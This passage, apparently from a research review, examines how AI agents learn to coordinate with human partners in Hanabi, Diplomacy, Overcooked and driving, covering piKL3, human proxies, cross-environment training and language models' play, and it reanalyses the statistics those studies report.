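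The paper describes piKL3 as outperforming human experts with unfamiliar partners. Its average score was 2.64 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 if the two sets of games are treated as independent. A paired comparison might be more precise, since the same people played with both piKL3 and the experts, but the paper doesn't report one. A safer conclusion is that piKL3 did about as well as the experts, and possibly better. That is still impressive, and the experts' low score shows how hard it is even for skilled people to play with strangers who may not share their conventions.

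In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned 60 cents per point. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the plain best response ($p = 0.097$). They reached the perfect score of 25 in 31.9 per cent of games with piKL3 and 22.5 per cent with the other agent ($p = 0.058$).

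Neither difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. The published p-values also match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests on the same averages and percentages give p-values of about 0.19 and 0.12. Each expert played many games, so the games weren't fully independent. The results lean towards piKL3, but they don't establish that its three stages improve on an ordinary best response to a clone. The researchers couldn't afford to test the stages separately.

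These people also didn't play with any data-free agent. Hu and colleagues thought it would be unfair to include one, because data-free agents score about 16 points with a human clone, while piKL3 and the plain best response score about 23. But the plain best response had trained with its clone, and piKL3 had trained with a model derived from one, so their higher scores partly reflect practice with the test partner. Both agents scored 6 points lower with real people in the first experiment. Scores from the earlier test of Other-Play with people aren't comparable, because that test used different players and let teams keep their points after losing all their lives. These experiments therefore don't show whether piKL3 plays better with people than an agent trained by Other-Play or off-belief learning, or by how much.

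### What an anchor costs

Hu and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs a lot of data. Carroll and colleagues cloned their Overcooked partners from a handful of games per kitchen, but the anchors in this section were trained on about 46,000 games of Diplomacy and 235,000 of Hanabi. Those records existed only because many people already played these games online. Making the data useful also took a lot of computation. Generating the new games for piKL3's first step took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors.

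Anchoring an agent to human play also preserves human mistakes. Suppose 99 per cent of players in a position make a poor move and 1 per cent make the right one. An agent that takes the single best action under the penalty switches to the right move only if it is better by $\lambda \log 99$, or about $4.6\lambda$. In Hanabi, that is 46 points when $\lambda = 10$, which is more than anyone can score. It is 9.2 points when $\lambda = 2$ and about half a point when $\lambda = 0.1$. This fits what Jacob and colleagues saw in their agents' games. Search was particularly good at preventing the loss of all three lives, which loses the team all its points, but the agents otherwise followed the clone's strategies. The penalty would preserve a small error that most people share.

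Lowering $\lambda$ corrects more errors, but it also lets the agent drop conventions that only look like errors. A move may have a low estimated value because the search model doesn't account for what people mean by it. The penalty treats bad habits and useful signals the same way, since both appear in the recordings as things people do.

The recordings also come from particular communities. All of piKL3's recorded games came from Board Game Arena, and Hu and colleagues say that many Hanabi experts play elsewhere and have their own well-known conventions. The 14 experts in their first experiment averaged 23.14 points with other experts and 19.29 with piKL3. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with piKL3 having learned a different community's habits. In Diplomacy, the researchers recruited tournament players partly through webdiplomacy.net, the site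 that supplied the training games, so the test is weaker evidence of how Diplodocus would do with people who had learned the game elsewhere.

A wrong anchor can be worse than none. A car anchored to the driving habits of a country that keeps left will do worse where people keep right than a car that picks a side at random. An anchor also doesn't help in a community split evenly between two conventions, because the clone gives each a probability of one half and the penalty favours neither. Hu and colleagues suggest adapting the anchor to each person over repeated games.

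## 2025: one Hanabi test for agents with and without human data

The people who tested piKL3 never played with an agent trained without human data, so that study couldn't compare the two approaches. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of agent in Hanabi under the same rules, with the same human proxies as partners instead of people. In two-player games, off-belief learning, which uses no human data, scored higher than every agent trained on 1,000 human games, but lower than an agent trained on about a hundred times as many.

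### Proxies built from 147,621 games

The researchers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. Players there learn the H-Group conventions, a written system that the site's community publishes and teaches. It specifies, for example, which card a hint refers to when the hint applies to several, and which card to discard when a player has no better move. Players combine the conventions differently depending on their skill, so the recorded games vary in style.

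Dizdarević and colleagues published only 3,079 of the games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. In each setting, 1,000 games are for training and the rest are for comparing versions of an agent. They kept the released set small to encourage methods that need little human data.

The proxies learned from the full collection. There are four, two for each number of players, and each began as a cloned policy with a memory of the game so far. The clones were fragile. When they played with copies of themselves, the two-player clones lost all their lives in 11 and 18 per cent of games, and the three-player clones in 76 and 66 per cent. The researchers therefore trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for leaving the clone. If $\tau$ is the clone and $\pi$ the proxy, the loss is

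$$L(\pi) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{RL}(\pi) + \lambda\, D_{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $L_{RL}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and $\lambda$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The two policies appear in the opposite order from the penalty in piKL. That penalty is largest when an agent makes moves its anchor almost never makes. This one is largest when the proxy almost never makes a move that the clone often makes, so it pushes the proxy to keep the whole range of the clone's habits.

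After this training, each proxy lost all its lives in at most 0.34 per cent of games. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points with copies of themselves, close to the human average of 23.09 in the recordings. The three-player proxies averaged 20.88 and 21.21, about 2 points less than people did.

A separate two-player experiment bears on how much of the benefit comes from starting with human play and how much comes from the penalty, a question the Diplomacy tournament left open. The researchers trained several agents from one clone, changing only $\lambda$, and had each play 5,000 games with itself.

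| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Games with zero points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

The clone predicted 67.4 per cent of human moves. Without a penalty, the agent became better than the clone at self-play, but it played badly with the clone and predicted less than half as many human moves. So in Hanabi, a human starting point was not enough to preserve human conventions through long self-play.

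The finished proxies run on the researchers' server, and nobody else can download them. To test an agent, a team must register the experiment in advance and receives a key for one run, with 1,000 games in each setting. This makes it hard to train many agents and keep the one that happens to suit the proxies. An optional second task is to predict people's moves in unpublished games.

### Checking that the proxies resemble people

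Dizdarević and colleagues first checked whether the extra training had made the proxies worse at predicting people's moves. In games kept out of training, each two-player proxy's most likely move matched the human's 63 per cent of the time. The clones' accuracy was 3 and 8 percentage points higher. The human's move was among the proxy's four most likely 95 per cent of the time. The three-player proxies' most likely moves matched the human's 43 and 44 per cent of the time.

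They also paired the proxies with the original clones. Most of these teams either did very well or failed completely, which suggests that the proxies and clones shared conventions but the clones still failed in unfamiliar positions. In a three-player experiment, a clone that averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself averaged 18.92 with two proxies.

Another check compared the proxies with people on how much a player knows about the cards it plays, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how often it gives a hint when it could. In two-player games, people averaged 0.44 on the first measure and 0.47 on the second, and both proxies were within 0.02 of those figures. This is weaker evidence, because an agent could hint as often as people do but mean something different by its hints.

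The researchers also annotated each move of one game between proxies and judged that 58 of the 66 followed the H-Group conventions. Most of the errors looked like confusion between two conventions, which the researchers considered a humanlike mistake. But one proxy also failed three times to play a blue 3 that it should have identified as playable.

These checks give good reason to think the proxies kept the common habits in the recordings. But every check relies on the recordings, on clones of the recordings, or on the researchers' own reading of a game. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the "ultimate validation" of the proxies requires play with people.

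### The scores, and how they depend on the amount of data

The researchers tested agents trained without human data, agents trained on the 1,000 released games, and a language model. For reference, they also tested a best response to a clone trained on the full collection. The table gives average scores with the proxies, followed by medians in brackets.

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
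|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 (22) | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Self-play with a penalty for leaving a clone | 1,000 | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | Text only | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
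| DeepSeek-R1 | Text only | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |
| The proxies themselves | Full collection | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |

Off-belief learning is missing from the three-player results because the researchers relied on networks that the method's inventors had already trained and published, and had no access to a three-player version. The original study showed that the method works with three players.

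Scores range from 0 to 25, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent games is at most 0.4. The 1.6-point gap between off-belief learning and the small-data best response is therefore unlikely to be due to lucky deals. It could still be due to luck in training, since the test used only one trained agent per method.

The data-free agents differ from one another by far more than that. Other-Play had a median score of 19 but an average of only 13.91, because many of its games ended in zero. If the rest averaged 20 points, about three in ten of all its games scored zero. Fictitious Co-Play did no better with a pool of 144 partners, four versions of each of 36 self-play agents. In Overcooked, the same method had beaten a best response to a clone trained on two and a half games per kitchen. In two-player Hanabi, a best response to a clone trained on 1,000 games beat Fictitious Co-Play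 by more than 5 points. Because both the game and the amount of data had changed, the Overcooked result can't safely be generalized to say that data-free methods beat those that use human data.

The small dataset had too few games to train a good clone. A clone trained on its 1,000 two-player games predicted 46 per cent of human moves, compared with 67 per cent for clones trained on the full collection, and averaged barely 2 points with the proxies. An agent that practised with this clone still did well, perhaps because it had to cope with the clone's behaviour but didn't have to imitate it. An agent trained by self-play with a penalty for deviating from the same clone did much worse in two-player games, because the penalty kept its play close to that of a poor clone.

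Predicting people's moves and cooperating with them were also different skills. Among the agents trained on 1,000 two-player games, the clone predicted human moves best and scored lowest, while the best-response agent predicted only 25 per cent of moves and scored highest. The researchers trained three versions of each of these agents and tested the one that best predicted the validation games, so selecting by score instead might have produced a different ranking.

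With the full collection, the best response overtook off-belief learning by about 1.6 points. If its score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in data, the two methods would score the same at roughly 10,000 two-player games. This estimate rests on only two data points and covers only one way of using the games. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't make good use of small human datasets. The comparison didn't include an agent that started from off-belief learning and was then given the 1,000 games. Such an agent might need far less data to correct its mistakes.

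Data made a larger difference with three players, where the full collection raised the best response's score from 11.89 points to 18.80. However, the three-player scores partly measure how well an agent plays with a copy of itself, because the test covers every combination of seats, including teams in which the tested agent fills two of the three places.

Besides having more data, the reference agent had practised with a partner similar to the proxies it was tested with. That partner was a clone of the full collection, and the proxies were refined from clones of the same collection. As one would expect given this similarity, the agent's two-player score of 22.59 is within 0.2 points of the proxies' own score. Real players from hanab.live would probably be less familiar to it.

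### Why the gap was so much wider in 2022

Agents trained without human data had scored about 7 points less than agents trained with it when playing with the piKL3 researchers' human clone. The corresponding gap was much smaller in the 2025 test.

| | Clone of Board Game Arena players, 2021–2022 | Proxies of hanab.live players, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People's average score in the recordings | 15.88 | 23.09 |
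| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 16.00 or 16.76 | 21.04 |
| Best response to a clone of the large dataset | 23.19 | 22.59 |

The best response scored about the same in both tests, so nearly all of the change comes from off-belief learning doing better. The version of off-belief learning probably isn't the reason, because both figures for the earlier test are for level 4, the level used in 2025, and they differ by less than a point.

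Differences between the players are a more plausible cause. Hanab.live players score higher and are taught a shared system, so their proxies may be more consistent partners. Their conventions may also be closer to those that off-belief learning produces. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) found that the most frequent conventions are the same in both.

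How the proxies were built could matter just as much. The earlier partner was a plain clone, which a stranger's unusual moves can push into positions it has never seen, where it may lose the game and score zero. The 2025 proxies had the extra self-play training, which raised two-player scores by 3 to 4 points over the plain clones even when they played with themselves. Off-belief learning gained between 4 and 5 points from one test to the other. A more robust partner could account for most of that gain, even if the agent's conventions were no closer to people's.

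Familiarity has an effect in the same direction, because in the earlier test the best response played with the same clone it had trained with. Separating the causes would require pairing one off-belief agent with both a plain clone and a refined proxy from each community. For now, neither gap is a reliable estimate of how much human data helps agents coordinate with people.

### What a proxy can miss

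A proxy can reproduce the common conventions in its data and still miss rare ones. To test this, Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the released two-player games, then looked at situations in which human players succeed far more often than the literal content of hints would predict.

In one situation, a player plays a card just after a colour hint to a different card, as in the finesse. In a sample of human games, such plays failed 61 percentage points less often than expected from the hints and visible cards alone. The clone's plays in this situation failed about 6 points more often than expected, a result statistically indistinguishable from no benefit. In the most common situation, where a player plays the newest card right after a colour hint to it, the clone did as well as the strongest off-belief agent.

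The human clone scored zero in every game with copies of itself, so Fukushima and Puphal studied it paired with an off-belief agent instead. That agent rarely gives hints meant to point elsewhere, which may have made the clone look worse. As a control, they cloned the off-belief agent from the same amount of data and paired that clone with the same partner. It largely kept its source's conventions, so the human clone's failure is not just a general effect of cloning from so few games.

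They did not test the proxies in the challenge, which learned from about sixty times as many two-player games. In the released games, about 1 per cent of plays come after a colour hint to another card. At that rate, 1,700 games contain about 400 examples and the full two-player collection contains about 25,000, so the proxies may have learned what the small clone did not. The published checks wouldn't show whether they did. A proxy could misplay every such situation and barely change its average accuracy, and Dizdarević and colleagues list no finesse among the conventions used in the game they annotated.

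The recordings also leave out many of the ways people fail, so a proxy built from them represents people playing better than usual. The released two-player games average 23.37 points, and none ended with the loss of all three lives. Fukushima and Puphal also analysed a broader sample of two-player games from the same site, which averaged 18.52. The full collection probably has the same bias, since its lowest two-player score is 1 and a game lost on lives scores zero.

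It is also unclear how the proxies respond to a partner with different habits. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that a proxy will take unexpected moves into account because its network has a memory of the whole game. But the recorded players all followed the H-Group conventions, and the extra training was self-play, so the proxies had little chance to learn how people react to a partner who doesn't follow those conventions. Some people would stop relying on finesses after one misunderstanding, or start giving simpler hints.

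Tests with real players are slower but feasible. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) reports a study in which 94 people each played six rounds of Hanabi, two with another person and two with each of two artificial agents. The researchers used the games to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. A proxy can't answer such a questionnaire, and Siu and colleagues found that people can strongly prefer one Hanabi partner to another even when the scores don't differ.

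### Language models at the Hanabi table

DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025, had no special training for Hanabi. On each turn the researchers gave it the rules and a written description of the game. In one version they added a few pages explaining the H-Group conventions, including the finesse. Those pages are a compact form of human information, since a clone has to learn the same rules from thousands of recorded moves.

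The explanation raised the two-player average from 5.43 to 9.91. Each average comes from only 100 games, but the difference is at least 2.8 times its standard error. The median stayed at zero, so at least half the games were lost. The remaining games must have averaged at least 19.8 points, so the model could play well with the proxies when it avoided fatal mistakes. Even with the conventions explained, it scored less than half as much as off-belief learning.

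With three players, the explanation made almost no difference. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average of any agent outside the two reference rows, but its lead over regularised self-play was about half a point, well within the error of a 100-game sample. The published three-player prompt also mistakenly swaps the number of information tokens with the number of lives, which may have lowered the model's score.

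Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. Each team played ten games. The best teams averaged about 15 to 18 points, while the researchers put experienced human players at about 18 to 23. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 with two players. This score isn't comparable with its score in the challenge, because it played with a copy of itself and teams kept their points after losing all their lives.

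The models' scores depended heavily on how much bookkeeping the program did for them. With the best prompt, the program listed which colours and numbers each card could still be. When four of the strongest models had to track this in their own notes, their average scores fell by 1.2 to 3.7 points. Some of what looks like poor coordination in language models is therefore a failure to keep track of shared information.

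Ramesh and colleagues also tested teams that combined two models. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok 3 Mini raised the average by about 1.7 points, so the mixed teams scored between the two. Self-play agents with private codes usually score much worse in mixed teams than with copies of themselves. Both models were trained on a great deal of human text, which may give them a common basis for interpreting hints, but the test covered only one pair of models and included no people. The strongest models in the study, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 play Hanabi.

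### Focal points learned from text

Language models can recognise the meanings that labels have for people, which Other-Play deliberately discards, so they might find the focal points that Schelling's respondents used. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this in small games, both with models that chose each move and with models that wrote a program to play the whole game.

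In one game, the players could meet at a lever worth 1.01 points or at one worth 1 point and marked with a big red arrow. Programs written by five models chose inconsistently, so they often failed to meet. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the highest payoff in this and similar games. No people played, so the experiment doesn't show which lever would work best with a human partner. Many people might choose the one with the arrow because the difference in payoff is so small.

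Labels helped when they pointed to only one answer. In a small card game with two equally good codes, nearly all the programs paired A with 1 and C with 2. An agent that ignored labels would have had to choose a safer option with a lower score. But in a version where the opposite pairing scored higher, some of the programs still used the alphabetical code, and their average score together fell.

The pet game from the off-belief study had no such obvious answer. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet. Some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they used "on" to mean a cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant a cat. Alphabetical order would also depend on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

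Models that chose each move had the same difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro recognised in its written reasoning that any code was arbitrary, then picked one and called it the usual choice. GPT-5.2 let Bob see the pet in about 75 per cent of trials. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, the rate fell to about 5 per cent, and it turned the light on regardless of which pet it saw. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution without help. Newer models did not improve steadily. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe solution much less often than GPT-5.2 had, although more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose it more often.

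The models matched people more closely in one game, Hint–Guess, where players do well by noticing how the options relate to what they see. Models that chose each move scored as well as people had in an earlier study and used the same strategies. In a reduced version of Hanabi, many failures began when one model assumed that its partner was following the H-Group principle of hinting only at cards worth playing, but the partner was not. The models had evidently learned human Hanabi conventions from text, but they did not share an understanding of when those conventions applied.

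Hayler and colleagues found that a short written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made the models consistently choose the safe solution in the pet game. The instruction does roughly what Other-Play does in training and has a similar drawback. In games where partners could have built a convention as they played, the models kept to the safe option and never formed one.

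## 2025–2026: varying the task instead of the partner

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, but most later researchers kept the kitchen fixed and varied the partners instead. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) returned to the earlier suggestion. Their agent practises only with copies of itself, in a different kitchen each time. It uses no recordings of people, and they present it as a route to agents that can work with humans "without requiring human data". *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also trains for unfamiliar kitchens, and reports outperforming its baselines in them with both human proxies and real people.

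### A new kitchen for every game

Let $S(\pi, \pi'; m)$ be the expected score of two policies in layout $m$, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the distribution of layouts that a program generates. Cross-Environment Cooperation, or CEC, maximises

$$J_{CEC}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\, S(\pi, \pi; m).$$

Fictitious Co-Play keeps $m$ fixed and averages over partners. CEC averages over layouts, and the partner is always the agent's own current policy.

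To build a kitchen, the program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and removes everything else. It puts an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving counter where at least one cook can reach them, adds a second set on the remaining walls, and chooses where the cooks start. It rotates about half the kitchens by 90 degrees. This produces up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ layouts. The agent trains for 3 billion steps, or about 12 million games if each lasts 256 steps, so it trains on at most about one in ten billion of the layouts and almost never repeats one.

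The program discards any layout whose objects are in the same places as in a standard kitchen, so the researchers can use the standard kitchens as unfamiliar test cases. But the test kitchens have the same walls as the training kitchens, so an agent tested in Counter Circuit has already walked around its central counter many times, with the pots and onions in other places.

### Which habits stop paying

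Jha and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small game in which two agents earn points while standing on different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents. In one self-play run, the agents may learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, and in another run they may learn the reverse. Fictitious Co-Play can produce an agent that goes up when its partner goes down. This works with either kind of partner, but they point out that it fails if a square moves even slightly to one side. When the squares and starting positions change in every game, "go up" is no longer a useful rule, so the agent has to learn to look for the squares.

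The CEC agents had never seen the fixed version in training, but they scored 0.931 in it with new partners. An agent that always responded perfectly to its partner would score 0.955.

However, varying the layout only removes habits that fail in some layouts. "Red takes the upper square, or the left one if they are level" works everywhere. It sometimes sends the agents to the farther squares, but each wasted step loses only 3 of the 200 points available, so training has only a weak reason to replace it. If two conventions $c$ and $c'$ are equally good in every layout, there is no reason at all to prefer one, because

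$$S(c, c; m) = S(c', c'; m) \text{ for every } m \quad \text{implies} \quad J_{CEC}(c) = J_{CEC}(c').$$

Two drivers who practised together on a million different roads would learn to steer well, but they could still settle on either side.

Agents trained on varied layouts can still score poorly with new partners, as a harder version of the game shows. Jha and colleagues added two pink squares, so that the agents could score on either the green pair or the pink pair. CEC's score with new partners fell from 0.931 to 0.404 in the fixed layout, and from 0.966 to 0.446 in new ones. Jha and colleagues call the drop in new layouts slight, though it is more than half. CEC still did better than population training, which scored 0.251 in the fixed layout and 0.005 in new ones. CEC's scores may have fallen because the agents chose different colours, or because the larger game was harder to learn.

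### Unfamiliar kitchens and unfamiliar positions

In Overcooked, CEC agents from separate runs averaged 130.5 points together across the five standard kitchens. Agents trained by self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T scored lower, even though they had trained in those kitchens. (E3T trains an agent with a copy of itself that acts partly at random, while a second network learns to predict the partner's actions.) In 100 newly generated kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero every time.

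Jha and colleagues recognised that agents can do well in cross-play just because every run learned the same habit, such as always going clockwise. They therefore also paired CEC agents with agents trained by the other methods, and the CEC agents cooperated with them about as well as the population-trained agents did.

An agent could also do well with new partners because it copes better with unfamiliar positions, whatever its conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested how much this matters. They paired agents from ten separate self-play runs, saved positions from those games, and used them as starting points for further self-play. The agents never trained with one another, but they got used to the positions that other agents create. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores shrank in all three kitchens where it had been large:

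| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Self-play from the saved positions |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures with new partners in Overcooked come from unfamiliar positions, and that the game is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination. An agent that gets a new kitchen in every game constantly faces unfamiliar positions, so CEC may owe much of its success to this practice. The practice would make the agent a better partner for people too, but it wouldn't show that the agent had found people's conventions. The largest remaining gap is in Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to agree on a direction.

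### What people thought of the agent

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. Each person played 200-step games with the different agents in random order and rated each one afterwards. The researchers also tested CEC agents that had trained for another 100 million steps in the test kitchen, again by self-play.

CEC scored significantly more with people than Fictitious Co-Play did ($p < .001$), although it had never trained in either kitchen. It scored less than E3T, which had trained in both. The paper's abstract says CEC outperforms competitive baselines "quantitatively and qualitatively" with real people, but CEC outscored only some of them.

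The ratings were more favourable to CEC, which scored better than the baselines on seven measures, including how well it adapted, how consistent it was and how frustrating it was to play with. The version with extra training also beat E3T significantly ($p < .01$). The seven ratings were closely related (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly answers to a set of questions correlate, was 0.874), so they are better treated as one result than as seven.

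CEC also had the fewest collisions with people. Jha and colleagues suggest that it learned a general norm of keeping out of the way, and that adapting to people who play badly may have lowered its score. Both explanations are plausible, but an agent can also avoid collisions by giving way when its own job is more urgent. The participants were all fluent English speakers, and the researchers note that a shared cultural background could have affected how participants played and judged the agents.

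### Private conventions survive varied tasks

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* tested CEC in a foraging game where a leftover convention does more damage. Two agents move around a grid with two goals and score only if both reach the same goal and stay there. The researchers varied the goals' locations during training and held some locations back for testing.

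Ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play both failed when the goals were in new locations. CEC handled new locations well with a familiar partner, but its score dropped with a new partner. When both the partner and the locations were new, CEC scored about half as much as the paper's own method, which also varies the partner. The researchers conclude that in this game, varied environments alone do not stop self-play agents from forming conventions.

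They don't identify the conventions in the foraging game, but one pair might always go to the goal nearer the first player, and another to the goal nearer the second. Both rules work wherever the goals are.

The same paper shows some of the conventions that survived in Overcooked. In Coordination Ring, a cook holding an onion in the bottom left corner can go up, which starts a clockwise trip, or right, which starts an anticlockwise one. Even after training in millions of kitchens, some of the separately trained CEC agents preferred up and others right, which is the same problem the drivers had.

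The researchers also measured how much eight separately trained agents differed in the actions they took in the same positions. A higher number means greater differences:

| Kitchen | Trained across many kitchens | Trained in this kitchen only |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.387 | 0.242 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.245 | 0.384 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.334 | 0.377 |
| Cramped Room | 0.222 | 0.261 |
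| Forced Coordination | 0.308 | 0.281 |
| Average | 0.299 | 0.309 |

(The right-hand column describes the partners used for Fictitious Co-Play.)

On average, the agents trained across many kitchens differed from one another almost as much as those trained in one. The measure counts harmless differences, and each group's positions came from its own games, so small gaps between the columns mean little. Still, the agents clearly had not converged on one way of cooking.

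### Varying the kitchen and the partner together

Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine variety in partners with variety in tasks by training E3T across many kitchens. The combination averaged 28.2 points in cross-play in the standard kitchens, compared with 130.5 for CEC alone. They thought that adding random partners to changing kitchens made training too noisy, and that a larger network and more training might help.

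Cross-Environment Co-Play, or CECP, applies the two stages of Fictitious Co-Play across the generated kitchens. The program trains several partners separately by CEC, then trains a new agent with early, middle and late versions of them:

$$J_{CECP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\; \pi_p \sim \mathcal{P}}\, S(\pi, \pi_p; m),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the partner population. This turns the surviving conventions into training material.

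The agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. One part of its network summarises the game so far as a list of numbers $z_t$. Another part uses $z_t$ and the agent's own action $a_t$ to predict the next state $s_{t+1}$, and training adds the penalty

$$L_{pred} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\right].$$

The next state depends partly on what the partner does. To predict that an onion will appear in a pot, for example, the agent has to anticipate that its partner will put it there. The policy uses the same summary, so whatever the network learns about the partner can affect the agent's actions. When the researchers removed the prediction task, cross-play scores clearly fell.

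A simple classifier could tell from the summary whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The agent's behaviour changed accordingly. In one position, the upper pot held two onions and the nearer pot on the right held one. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually used the nearer pot, apparently relying on the partner to help fill the pots. With a weak partner, it more often took its onion to the upper pot, which ensured one soup. When it played with people, its estimate of their skill loosely matched how much experience they said they had with the game.

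The researchers compared CECP with earlier methods in the five standard kitchens and in 100 generated kitchens held out of training. CECP had the highest average cross-play score in the standard kitchens, even though the single-kitchen methods had trained there and it had not. In the generated kitchens, the single-kitchen methods failed, and CECP beat CEC.

Then 73 people, also recruited through Prolific, each played one 200-step game with each of six agents in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Across the two kitchens, CECP scored significantly higher than every other agent. Participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. E3T was not among the six, although it had outscored CEC with people in the earlier study. No one in either study played in a generated kitchen, so the evidence about new people in new kitchens comes from two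 layouts whose walls the agents had already encountered.

### Neither study tested an agent trained on human play

The agents that people played with were:

| Method under test | Participants | Agents | Trained on human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEC | 80 | Self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, E3T, CEC, CEC with extra training, and self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents trained in a different kitchen | None |
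| CECP | 73 | Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, CEC, CECP | None |

(CoMeDi is the method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, and PACE rewards an agent for identifying its partner.)

These studies can therefore support claims about which data-free method works best, such as Jha and colleagues' summary on their website, "Environment diversity > Partner diversity". CECP's later results suggest that an agent benefits from both. But beating other data-free agents doesn't show whether human data would improve either method. The studies do show that an agent can become a useful partner in these kitchens without human data, but not that it has nothing to gain from such data.

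An earlier study from an overlapping group of researchers did include agents trained on human play. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, the average scores with people included these:

| Training | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a human clone | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA fitted to the MEP population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
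| GAMMA with human data added | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The version of GAMMA with human data scored highest in both kitchens, though not all the differences in that study were significant. The single clone did much worse than MEP in one kitchen and much better in the other, so even a comparison that includes one human-trained agent could be misleading if it covers only one kitchen. These scores are not directly comparable with those of CEC or CECP because the studies used different participants and procedures.

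The CECP researchers already had the material for a direct test. Besides their test proxies, they cloned a second set of policies from Carroll and colleagues' recordings, using 13 games for each of the two kitchens in the human study, but they report no agent that practised with them. They could have trained two copies of a finished CECP agent further in the same kitchen for the same number of steps, one with the clone and the other with its usual simulated partners. If people then did equally well with both copies, that would be evidence that this amount of human data adds little.

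The result might well depend on the game. In Overcooked, an agent can see which way a person is walking and follow within a few steps, so it may not need to know the person's habits beforehand. In the foraging game, an agent could wait to see which goal its partner approaches. Watching helps less when a partner's intentions are hidden or when the first mistake does serious damage, as in Hanabi. The CECP researchers suggest trying their method in kitchens where players have different information, but neither they nor Jha and colleagues have tested people in such a setting.

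## 2026: how much human data driving agents need

None of the Overcooked studies of CEC and CECP compared the same agent with and without human data. Researchers who train driving agents have made that comparison and also varied the amount of data. Driving suits the question because a programmer can write some of its goals, such as arriving without hitting anything, into a reward, while much of the rest is partly custom. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out that self-play agents may settle on either side of the road and may pass much closer together than people would find comfortable, because each one drives only among copies of itself.

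### Nine reward terms and no recordings

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving agent trained without any recordings of people. Its simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each, and a single network controls every road user. Each one starts at a random place, facing a random direction, and drives to a random goal. Together they cover 1.6 billion kilometres in a training run.

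The reward adds up nine terms:

| Term | Effect on the agent's reward |
|---|---|
| Goal | Gains 1 point for each goal reached |
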